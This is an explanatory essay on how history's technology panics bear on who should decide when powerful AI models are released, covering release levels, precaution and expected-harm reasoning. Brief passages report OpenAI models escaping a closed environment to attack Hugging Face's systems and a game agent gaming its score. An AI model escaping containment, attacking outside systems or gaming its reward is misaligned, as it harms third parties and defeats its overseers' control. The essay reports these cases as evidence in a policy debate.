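# Past technology fears and the question of who decides when powerful AI is released

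## The two questions and the words they need

People have often feared a new technology before it came into general use. Fears about artificial intelligence (AI) date back to at least around 1950, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would hand important decisions to computers and that automation would put many of them out of work. Arguments about how seriously to take such fears rely heavily on history. Some people point to inventions that caused alarm and then did little harm. Others point to leaded gasoline, DDT and secondhand tobacco smoke, which are among the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) where the evidence justified action long before anyone took it. A second argument is about who should judge when a powerful AI system is safe enough for the public to use: the company that built it, a government, citizens, or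 nobody in advance.

Timing connects the two questions. A fear about a technology is a forecast made before the evidence is in. The decision to release the technology falls in the same period, so whoever makes it has to act on an untested forecast. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that biological risks might soon follow the cybersecurity risks his company had found in its models, and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own might not be far behind. Nobody could check that forecast in June, but Anthropic was selling models that month, and each launch relied on some guess about whether the forecast was right.

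Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, thought it infeasible to wait for long-term evidence of consequences when a system is powerful and high-risk. She also saw a difficulty in choosing who decides, because developers probably understand their own systems best, but understanding the effects on everyone else takes expertise from many fields, which a single organization rarely has.

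### Panics, alarms and warnings

A technology panic is widespread public alarm about a new technology that is out of proportion to the harm the technology does. People can see the alarm as it happens, but whether it is disproportionate becomes clear only after any harm has had time to appear. The word "panic" therefore suits only past episodes, and someone who applies it to a current fear assumes that the fear is disproportionate, which is the point in dispute.

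A false alarm is a warning about a harm that was not real. It doesn't have to cause a panic, since one scientist with a faulty experiment can raise a false alarm that hardly anyone hears. Some panics are not false alarms, because the public can panic over a harm that is real but small. A missed warning is a correct warning that nobody acted on in time, as with leaded gasoline. A heeded warning is a correct warning that led to action, after which people avoided or reduced the harm.

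Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will not bear heavy trucks. The bridge is either weak or sound, and the city either bans trucks or lets them cross. Two of the four possible outcomes are errors.

| | Restriction imposed | No restriction |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm real** | Heeded warning: the ban prevents or reduces the harm | **Error.** Missed warning, or "false negative": the harm happens |
| **Harm not real** | **Error.** Needless restriction, or "false positive": people lose the benefits and gain no safety | False alarm that did no damage: inaction was right |

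The city chooses the column of this table but not the row, and when it decides, it does not know which row it is in. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, is in the same position on the day of a launch. Holding the model back puts the developer in the left-hand column, and releasing it without limits puts the developer in the right-hand one.

In the left-hand column, the city bans trucks, so the bridge stands whether or not the engineer was right. Drivers who have to go the long way round may well conclude that the ban was pointless. Until somebody tests the bridge, outsiders may be unable to tell a ban that prevented a collapse from a needless one. The city would learn more by letting the trucks cross, but if the engineer was right, the bridge could collapse with trucks on it.

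Some things do not fit the table well. A harm that nobody foresaw belongs in the top right-hand cell, but it is not really a missed warning, because nobody gave one. Harm and restriction also come in degrees. A month's delay and a permanent ban both count as restrictions, but the consequences of being wrong about them are very different.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" come from statistics by way of health and environmental regulation, where usage varies. The European Environment Agency lists "false alarms", "regulatory abuse" and "regulatory false positives" among the names in use. The agency itself defines a false negative as a case where early warnings existed but no preventive action followed, and a false positive as a case where a government regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary. This definition of a false positive is narrower than a false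 alarm because it excludes baseless scares that no government acted on. The regulatory term is wider in another respect. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) applies it to over-regulation of minor risks as well as to regulation of risks that do not exist. A tally of past false alarms is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it used.

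With AI the restriction often comes from the developer and not from a regulator, so "restriction" in the table covers both.

### From internal use to open weights

Developers can release an AI system to varying degrees. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) rejects the choice between open and closed as a false dichotomy, and Solaiman, who studied systems announced between 2018 and 2022, set out six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. For most purposes, four terms are enough. To follow them, it helps to know that a trained model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or "weights", and that anyone who has those numbers and enough computing power can run the model.

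Internal use is a developer's own use of a model that outsiders cannot access. Solaiman notes that, at the extreme, the public does not know the model exists. Internal use can still be heavy and have large effects. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with an unreleased version of the company's Claude model.

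In a limited release, the developer gives the model only to chosen users, often before releasing it to everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A developer can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published successively larger versions of its language model GPT-2.

Wide release makes a model available to anyone who signs up or pays. The weights normally stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. The developer can then watch for risky behavior, cap requests and cut off accounts. Specialists call this structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to put regulators in charge of who gets which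 tier of access, points out that under existing schemes each developer makes all these decisions for its own interface.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it. People often call such models "open source", whether the developer publishes everything, including the source code and training data, or keeps some parts back. The difference matters little for control, since in either case users can weaken or remove the safety filters, and the developer has little way of knowing who has done so. The main practical barrier is hardware, because ordinary computers cannot run the largest models.

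These forms of access differ most in whether the developer can revoke them. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the company was disabling both models for all customers in order to comply, and objected that this meant recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that by July 1 the government had lifted the controls and Anthropic was restoring access. So even a very wide release can be reversible, in the sense that the developer can stop further use, but the developer cannot undo what users have already done. Someone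 who used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software would still know about the flaw after the model was shut down.

Open weights can't be switched off this way, because neither the developer nor a government can recall copies that strangers have already made. Weights can also get out by accident. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion first as a hosted service and later as a download, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. If a developer limits the download to approved users, the release stays reversible only as long as those users keep the file from spreading. Solaiman concludes that such a limit puts some obstacle in the way but is unreliable as a technical safeguard.

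Internal use of an AI model can cause harm outside the company, but some proposals for testing before release put it roughly at the safe end of the scale. An October 2026 opinion piece in the Observer separates the pace of development from the pace of release and compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which may make dangerous compounds as long as these are tested before they reach the pharmacy. The comparison works if what is in the laboratory stays there. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models had broken out of a closed environment during an exercise and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran for days before Hugging Face itself raised the alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. It did not involve any decision to release a model. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have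 About Regulating AI*, concludes that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

### Who decides now, and where people disagree

As of December 2026, developers in the United States decide for themselves when to release a model and to whom, and the government mostly advises. In an executive order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies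 signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The June shutdown shows that officials can also intervene by other routes. China has gone further and requires security assessments for certain generative AI services.

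The dispute sharpened in 2026 because there were now events to compare with the forecasts. The limited release of Mythos Preview in April alarmed officials who had until then opposed regulation, and the Hugging Face attack followed in the summer. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Days later Amodei called for a slower pace of development. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos welcomed the call for breathing space but objected that companies which profit from their products should not be the only ones to judge how much risk society accepts. In November Mills reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some of them thought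 the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and there was debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

There are three main positions on how far past fears should guide the response to present ones. The first is that earlier fears of technology were mostly wrong, so fears about AI should be heavily discounted until evidence of harm appears. The second is that a fear deserves weight whenever the harm could be permanent, even if most past alarms were false. People who hold this view often appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that a serious possible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved it. The third is that the record settles little, because the answer depends on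 the reference class, the set of past cases considered comparable to AI.

The first camp would leave release decisions to developers, under standards that they set and audit among themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the September accord as a path toward this kind of self-regulation. The second camp would have independent evaluators, bodies outside the developer, test a model before release and would give governments the power to stop it. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* demands roughly this. The third would let citizens decide, for instance through a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to study the question, deliberate, and recommend or decide. The last would have nobody decide in advance, and holds that wide access is safer than leaving the most powerful models with the few companies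 that built them.

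## The case that past fears were mostly wrong

People who would heavily discount fears about AI usually begin with a list of inventions that once frightened the public and are now part of ordinary life. Few of them set the reasoning out formally, but it amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. New technologies regularly cause alarm.
2. The ruin that people feared did not come.
3. The benefits were large.
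4. So alarm alone is weak evidence of danger, and it should not delay the release of a new technology.

The Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* (2026) covers nine past technology fears, from writing, which Socrates in Plato's *Phaedrus* feared would weaken memory, to the internet. In the 1890s, critics of the bicycle warned that riders would develop a disfiguring "bicycle face". The Dossier took its cases from Techlashed, an online timeline of technology-driven moral panics that Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University built largely with AI. The writer Louis Anslow keeps a similar collection called Pessimists Archive, which is meant to remind people of past hysteria, according to Freethink's *Louis Anslow*.

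Such collections show that alarm is common but not how common, because they leave out inventions that caused no alarm, such as the telephone. In a March 2026 New York Times article that Currier (2026) quotes, Andrew Heisel reports reviewing over 40,000 articles, including three decades of headlines about the telephone, and finding no evidence of panic. Yet the early telephone could be dangerous. Al Jazeera's *150 عاما على "ألو" الأولى* ("150 years since the first hello") retells Heisel's story of a man who died in 1911 when he lifted the receiver, because telephone and power lines had touched. Heisel attributes the calm partly to the admiration Americans then had for inventors and partly to the cord, which kept people from using the telephone all day.

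The Dossier's version of the first premise, that every transformative technology is met with dread, is therefore too strong. Ben Landau-Taylor's history of technological doom, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), also counts against it. He finds no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would end civilization. Later in the nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took almost no notice. Mass fear that technology would end civilization began only after the First World War.

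### What became of the fears

Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay is the closest match to the AI debate because it deals with predictions of collapse and extinction, whereas most lists of panics deal with novels, jazz and children's morals. He covers air war in the 1930s, then radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. In his account, each popular scare develops in much the same way. Intellectuals describe a process that would destroy civilization if it went to its conceivable extreme. Some of them vividly describe this happening within a decade or two, and activists, journalists and novelists then repeat the description without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest. He thinks the error is to move from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

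Not all of Landau-Taylor's cases support the second premise as well as he suggests. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in the 1930s that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. It didn't, but the bombing came, and Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed around seven percent of Europe's population. Someone who had planned for a catastrophe on Baldwin's advice would not have been foolish. Landau-Taylor also credits industry with solving pollution through scrubbers, lined landfills and substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, but he adds that most wealthy countries made such improvements compulsory in the 1970s. That looks at least partly like a warning that people heeded. Separating cases like these from actual false alarms requires checking each one, as Hansen and colleagues did with 88 alleged false alarms.

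The third premise is the least disputed. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, says the main lesson of history is that technology makes lives better. Meigs, in *Ignore the Tech Naysayers*, adds that people stop noticing gains such as antibiotics and air travel once they are used to them. City Journal's *Why We Shouldn't Panic About AI* applies the same reasoning to jobs, arguing that mechanical looms made cloth so much cheaper that the textile industry ended up employing far more people than before.

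The gains from industrialization took longer to reach workers than this account implies. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* also describes industrialization as a huge long-run gain, but it cites "Engels' Pause", roughly the three decades before the 1840s, when productivity and profits rose but wages and living standards did not. The Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, were wrong about what machinery would do to England over a century, but many of them were right about their own prospects.

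### Permissionless innovation and the tech panic cycle

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, draws a rule for governments from this history. He has written dozens of essays on what he calls "technopanics". In Technology Liberation Front's *On Isolation & Inattention Panics* (2018), he says of fears about innovation that "there really is nothing new under the sun", and argues that academics, politicians and parents panic over the same problems with each new device. His rule is "permissionless innovation", which means that people should be free to develop and release new technologies without asking first, and governments should deal with problems as they arise. In September 2026 he told the columnist John Stossel, in Townhall's *Free AI* (2026), that technology had been "a friend of humanity" and that AI would be too, "if we allow it".

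In a 2016 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer accepts an exception to the rule. He says some precaution may be necessary where an innovation threatens "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm". He calls this an "anti-catastrophe principle" and intends it to be much narrower than the ordinary precautionary principle. He was objecting to a speech in which the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, had discussed AI and 3D printing alongside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Thierer thinks most emerging technologies pose no comparable threat and that informal tools such as industry codes of conduct suit them better, though he thinks a treaty limiting "killer robots" is worth investigating.

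*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) gives lawmakers more specific advice, based on a "tech panic cycle" with four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the technology, and critics who can't yet point to misuse warn of imaginary harms. In "Rising Panic", politicians repeat the warnings, industries threatened by the technology join in, and news outlets compete for the most alarming story. Fear peaks, then subsides in "Deflating Fears" as the public uses the technology and comes to like it. By "Moving On", society has absorbed the technology and critics have turned to a newer one.

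People who argue that past fears were mostly wrong use recorded music as one of their main examples. In the 1920s American newspapers blamed jazz, which records had brought into homes, for suicide, murder and delinquency among girls, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. Musicians feared losing work, and in 1942 their American union banned its members from making records. A poll found that 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against the union, which eventually dropped the ban in return for royalties. Film raised similar fears. In 1916 Herbert Samuel, the British Home Secretary, held the cinema largely responsible for a rise in juvenile delinquency, but in 1932, when he was Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that there would probably be more crime without it.

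Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage and urged policymakers to pause any law aimed directly at it until the fourth. They describe the fourth stage as the one in which the predicted disaster has failed to arrive. If a fear is correct, that stage never comes, and a government following their advice would still be waiting when the harm happened. They do allow for laws against actual harms, which is reasonable for harms that build up slowly and can be reversed, but is little help with sudden ones.

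Their film case is also weaker evidence about leaving a technology alone than it seems, since by their own account politicians regulated film content heavily in the 1920s, and British censors banned *The Public Enemy* outright. The cycle also doesn't specify when fear will deflate, so almost any course of events would fit it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, yet more than three years later Stossel was writing about street protests against AI and about AI executives who wanted to slow down. That fear may still deflate.

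### Why alarm might recur without danger

People who hold this position offer several explanations for the long run of false alarms. Thierer draws on Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of innovation, who traced resistance to psychological habits such as loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. He thought people were most likely to oppose a technology when its risks seemed close and its benefits distant. Established industries also oppose products that threaten their income, as the dairy industry did with margarine. Grady and Castro add that snobbery played a part, since cheap novels and five-cent cinemas were popular with the working class and offended the people who had previously decided what others read and watched.

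CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* argues that frightening stories draw larger audiences than happy ones and that companies and commentators exploit this. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, accuses the AI industry of reviving talk of extinction whenever it drops out of the news, because attention brings investment. This would explain why some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies selling it. The theory of threatened incumbents fits the scribe Filippo de Strata, who attacked printing in the 1470s partly because it was ruining scribes, but it has trouble explaining warnings from AI companies. Financial motives are a reason to check warnings and an equally good reason to check reassurance, because a company with a model to sell also benefits when the public is calm.

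All of these explanations affect how much evidence an alarm provides. An alarm indicates danger only to the extent that people raise it more often over dangerous technologies than over harmless ones. Suppose that 5 percent of new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that people raise the alarm over 95 percent of the dangerous ones and 90 percent of the harmless ones. An alarm then raises the probability of danger from 5 percent to only about 5.3 percent. If people raise the alarm over only 30 percent of the harmless ones, the probability rises to about 14 percent. Each harmless technology that arrived without alarm, as the telephone did, therefore makes an alarm somewhat more informative.

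The probability is at least 5 percent in both cases. An uninformative alarm is no reason to be confident that a technology is safe, so the estimate has to come from other evidence.

### Preston's radio study and Orben's cycle

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston published a study of the taste for radio and movie crime dramas among hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted, and that many consumed the dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The heavier consumers were more nervous and fearful, had worse general health, and ate and slept less well. Americans owned 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and 44 million by 1940.

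The Dossier lists Preston's finding among its nine failed fears. The psychologist Amy Orben opens her account of the pattern, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), with the same study. She classes it with early research that takes a "causationist" view, which treats a whole medium as a single cause affecting all children in the same way. A comparison of heavy and light listeners can't support that view. Nervous children may have sought out crime dramas, or trouble at home may have caused both the nerves and the listening. There is also little reason to expect a 6-year-old and a 16-year-old to react alike.

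Orben uses "technology panic" for any period when the general population worries intensely about a technology, whether or not the worry is excessive. Her "Sisyphean cycle", named after the king in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill forever, begins with that worry. People tend to assume that technology changes society and that society can do little to steer it. In one study, 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped. When a new device fills children's free time while a social problem is in the news, people readily connect the two.

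Politicians then take up the worry. Doing so lets them appear as champions of children against a powerful industry, and it can draw attention away from harder problems such as inequality. In 1954 Senator Estes Kefauver became well known partly by investigating comic books. But politicians can't readily say whether the technology does harm, so they pass the question to scientists by funding or commissioning research.

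Scientists who study these fears gain money and prestige but have little theory to build on. They have asked whether children become addicted to radio, comics, television, video games and social media, starting nearly from the beginning each time. They first ask what the medium does to children in general, and only later which children are affected, by which content, and whether the medium causes the problem or the problem leads children to use the medium. By the time better studies arrive, the public has usually moved on to a newer technology, and funding and attention follow.

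Orben's last stage is a problem for the second premise. In her account, people stop worrying about radio because television has arrived, not because evidence has settled the question. Landau-Taylor likewise says that people simply wander away from a predicted apocalypse. A list of abandoned fears is therefore partly a list of fears the public lost interest in. This hardly matters for radio drama, since few people today think it ruined a generation, but researchers have argued for years about the harm from television and social media, two more of The Dossier's nine.

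Orben also does not infer that new fears are false. She writes that truly harmful technologies may not exist yet but are "just a matter of time". She draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects become obvious, it may be too embedded in daily life to change easily. This is a direct argument against waiting for a panic to pass. But she finds the precautionary principle too extreme. As one alternative, she raises a "science court" of experts that would recommend policies before the evidence was complete, with continual monitoring so that governments could correct their mistakes.

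### How much the argument proves

The history of past technology fears suggests that a fear deserves little weight unless someone can explain how the harm would happen. It provides weaker support for the stronger conclusion that fears about AI are false.

The Dossier comes close to the strong conclusion. It grants that AI could turn out differently, but calls the historical ledger "nearly one-sided" and bets that the pattern will hold. Grady and Castro title one of their lessons "This Time Is Not Different", although they accept that deepfakes and some other risks are real. UnHerd's *Beware apocalypse fever* (2026) makes the most sweeping claim, that predictions of apocalypse have an "unbroken" record of failure, but the article is about doomsday belief in general. The blogger Scott Alexander objects that failed fears about other things cannot show that the fear of AI is false.

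Property and Freedom Society's *the pessimists have been wrong for two hundred years* (2026) offers a different reassurance by blaming users, arguing that technology has no moral agency and only magnifies intentions people already have. That may be true, but it does little to justify releasing a powerful tool widely, because doing so also gives the tool to people with bad intentions.

Landau-Taylor doubts that the technology of 2026 is close to destroying civilization, but he thinks each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. He asks for a full argument that skips no critical step. This demand is stricter than it sounds, because a prediction can have a mechanism and a curve and still be wrong. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues used both in a calculation, published in *Science*, that population growth would run to infinity on November 13, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday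 predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that researchers met in Vienna that day to discuss what such predictions are good for.

The Dossier took its evidence from Maynard's timeline, but Maynard draws neither conclusion from it. His Future of Being Human initiative files the timeline under *Responsible Innovation* and also lists it in *Advanced Technology Transitions*, along with an essay urging people to ask critical questions about transformative technology "before it's too late". The initiative also lists a piece that treats manipulation by advanced AI as a growing risk, so cataloguing past panics evidently doesn't rule out worrying about AI.

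Thierer's remark to Stossel is close to the strong conclusion, while his anti-catastrophe principle is a version of the modest one that sets a high standard for delaying a release. Someone would have to show that the harm was tangible, immediate and, as he adds elsewhere in the 2016 essay, highly probable. Testers can sometimes show this for a model that breaks into software. But hardly anyone could show it in advance for dangers that would appear only after millions of people had used a model, so the release would go ahead.

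## The case that fear deserves weight when the harm could be permanent

Thierer would delay a release only if someone could show that the harm was highly probable. That standard suits mistakes people can recover from. A city that ignores an engineer's warning and lets trucks cross a weak bridge may lose lives, but it can rebuild the bridge and heed the next warning. After a total and permanent loss, nobody is left to apply the lesson. People who make this argument can accept that most past alarms were false and still deny that the record settles how to respond to a warning of irreversible harm.

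### Jonas's "heuristics of fear"

The philosopher Hans Jonas developed this view in detail. In a 1972 address, later included in his *Philosophical Essays* (1974), he argued that earlier moral thinkers could leave the distant future to chance because human action hardly affected it. Cities rose and fell, but nature and the human species stayed much the same. Modern technology can change both, and people's ability to predict its effects lags behind their ability to produce them. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

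Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984) turns this conclusion into a method he called the "heuristics of fear". When the stakes are very large and prediction is poor, people have to choose before they know which forecast is right. Jonas's rule for such cases, quoted in Dinneen's *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014), is to give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss".

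Jonas thought fear helps people discover what they value, which is why he called it a "heuristic", from the Greek word for discovering. His reasoning, as Ferguson (2025) explains in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, is that people recognize an evil more quickly, and with less disagreement, than a good. Someone who can't define a good human life may still recoil from a picture of a ruined planet, and that reaction shows what she would want to protect.

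This kind of fear takes effort. People fear violent death without trying, and Thomas Hobbes built his politics on that fear, but few feel anything like it on behalf of strangers who will live in two hundred years. Jonas therefore thought people had a duty to imagine distant disasters vividly enough to be moved by them. Ferguson reads this as a duty to imagine, not to feel, since it is doubtful that anyone can produce an emotion on command. Jonas granted that what people fear most may not be what most deserves fear, and he called fear a useful "first word" in moral inquiry but not the last.

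He also limited the rule to gambles with the existence or the "essence" of humanity as a whole, which he said nobody may take. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) quotes his reason, which is that responsibility exists only as long as humans do, so keeping humanity in existence comes before every other responsibility. Fears about jobs, children's sleep or even thousands of deaths fall outside the rule, and people may weigh those harms against benefits in the usual way.

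In Jonas's ban, "essence" is harder to interpret than "existence." According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas thought that if technology removed all drudgery, people would lose their dignity, because nothing they did would really matter. If that loss counts as a loss of essence, the ban could cover almost any sufficiently successful automation.

Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so it would be "the height of injustice" to mock them later because things turned out less badly. This argument is fair to warnings that were heeded, but it would also excuse every false alarm. Jonas himself worried less about nuclear war than about slow ruin through rising production, consumption and population. Landau-Taylor counts overpopulation and exhausted resources among the scares that the public simply abandoned.

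Jonas was also criticized for wondering whether only a benign tyranny could impose the necessary austerity, and whether rulers might need Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood told for the public good. Dinneen argues that Jonas raised these possibilities as warnings, to frighten people into changing by choice while they still could. Even so, governing through fear has a weakness, because officials who exaggerate dangers to win cooperation give the public less reason to believe them when a danger is real.

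### Clark's "appropriate fear"

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a case for fear in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a talk to a Berkeley conference. He contrasted AI with the frightening shapes he saw in his dark bedroom as a child, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he turned on the light. When people turn on the light and look at AI, he said, they find real creatures.

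Jonas asked people to imagine disasters, whereas Clark pointed mostly to things he had seen. In 2016 he and Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, wrote about a program playing a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it kept circling in the middle of the course to hit the same high-scoring barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire as it went. Clark sees the same problem in a language model whose training only roughly captures what people want from it. He added that Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, and that AI systems had begun writing parts of the software used to build their successors.

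Clark's conclusion was much milder than Jonas's, and he did not ask for any delay. He called himself an optimist about making AI safe, and he wanted the public to force companies to publish what they know about matters such as job losses and misaligned models. That data would help outsiders judge the size of the danger, but it would prevent harm only if somebody acted on it. Clark also said that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is guaranteed to lose, which goes too far, because a person who ignores a false alarm loses nothing.

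### How likely the danger has to be

Jonas's rule and Clark's talk both leave open how likely a danger must be before a developer should hold a model back. A short calculation gives an answer. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the danger is real
- *H*, the harm if the danger is real and the developer releases the model at once
- *e*, the share of that harm that delay averts
- *B*, the benefit that people lose through delay

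*H* and *B* have to be in the same unit, such as lives or dollars. If the developer releases now, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If it holds back, the expected harm falls to *p* × (1 − *e*) × *H*, but people lose *B*. Delay therefore removes *p* × *e* × *H* of expected harm at a cost of *B*, and holding back is worthwhile when

*p* × *e* × *H* > *B*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *H* gives the threshold for *p*, *B* / (*e* × *H*), above which the developer should hold back. If *H* is 100 and *B* is 1, the threshold is 1 percent when delay averts all of the harm and 5 percent when it averts only a fifth. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for any AI model. The table keeps *B* at 1 and varies the harm.

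| Harm (*H*) | Threshold if delay averts all the harm | Threshold if delay averts a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Delay is never worthwhile |
| 100 | 1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

When the harm is only twice the benefit, the danger has to be at least as likely as not before delay is justified, which is close to Thierer's standard. When the harm is a hundred times the benefit, a rather unlikely danger is enough. Suppose again that 5 percent of new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that people raise the alarm so freely that an alarm increases the probability of serious danger to only 5.3 percent. That still exceeds both thresholds in the middle row, though it barely exceeds the second. So someone can regard alarms as nearly worthless evidence and still favor delay. The argument then depends on the 5 percent assumption and the size of the harm, and critics should focus their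 objections on those.

Estimates of *e* need as much justification as estimates of *p*. A pause averts much of the harm if engineers use the time to repair the software flaws that a model can find, but almost none if a competitor releases a similar model a week later. If the pause lets a less careful developer take the lead, *e* is negative, and waiting is not justified no matter how high the chance of danger is.

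Developers also have options between wide release and no release. Suppose that with *H* at 100, a limited release averts half the harm and people lose a fifth of the benefit, so *e* is 0.5 and *B* is 0.2. The limited release beats wide release once *p* passes 0.4 percent. Holding the model back completely averts the other half of the harm, but people lose the remaining 0.8 of the benefit, so it becomes the best choice only when *p* passes 1.6 percent.

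Permanence mainly affects *H*, which has to include everything people would lose afterwards, while *B* stops growing on the day the model is released. Jonas would still have rejected the formula for his own cases, because it lets a large enough benefit justify gambling with humanity's existence.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The formula also assumes that somebody can estimate *p* before the release. David Collingridge, on whom Orben draws, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people usually can't do this when it would help most. While a technology is new, they could change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify the change. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories and customers have come to depend on the technology, as happened with leaded gasoline, so changing it is slow and expensive.

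The dilemma is a problem for precaution as well as for waiting. A government that acts early has to guess at a technology's effects, so it may restrict the wrong thing.

Collingridge responded by giving up on accurate forecasting and favoring technologies that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. For AI, this favors keeping models on a developer's own servers over releasing their weights, which nobody can recall. But mistakes can still be hard to correct even when the developer can switch a model off. If hospitals and banks come to depend on the model, switching it off causes harm too, and correcting a mistake becomes harder with every customer who joins.

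### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

Many governments have written a rule like this into law as the precautionary principle. Dinneen reports that scholars generally credit Jonas with its theoretical foundation, although he never used the term. The policy is slightly older than his book. Sunstein (2003) writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that West Germany based its environmental policy on a precursor, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s.

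Versions of the precautionary principle differ a great deal. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, covers any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, much as drug regulators put it on manufacturers. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* calls these the weak and strong versions.

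Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that the strong version gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. If a government closes nuclear plants for fear of an accident, power companies may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people too. An AI model that finds software flaws raises the same problem. A strict reading of the strong version prohibits releasing the model widely, because that helps attackers, and also prohibits holding it back, because that leaves defenders without a tool for finding the flaws first.

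Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems usable only because people look at some of the risks and miss the rest. He blames this partly on loss aversion and partly on a tendency to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference. People also worry more about hazards that come readily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about less vivid ones, such as heat waves. Self-interest also contributes, as when European farmers invoked precaution to keep out American competitors who grew genetically modified crops.

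His argument is much less effective against the weak version. Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster makes sense, and he compares precaution at its best to insurance. The formula above meets his main demand because it weighs the harm of release against the losses from delay. Any dangers that delay creates should be counted in *B*.

The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* defends a broader use of the precautionary principle. It argues that a government needs less evidence to act on a possible hazard than a scientist needs to establish a cause, and that precaution matters most for emerging technologies, where much more is unknown than known. Scientists and officials took more than 40 years, from the 1940s to the 1980s, to turn what they knew about smoking and lung cancer into protection for the public.

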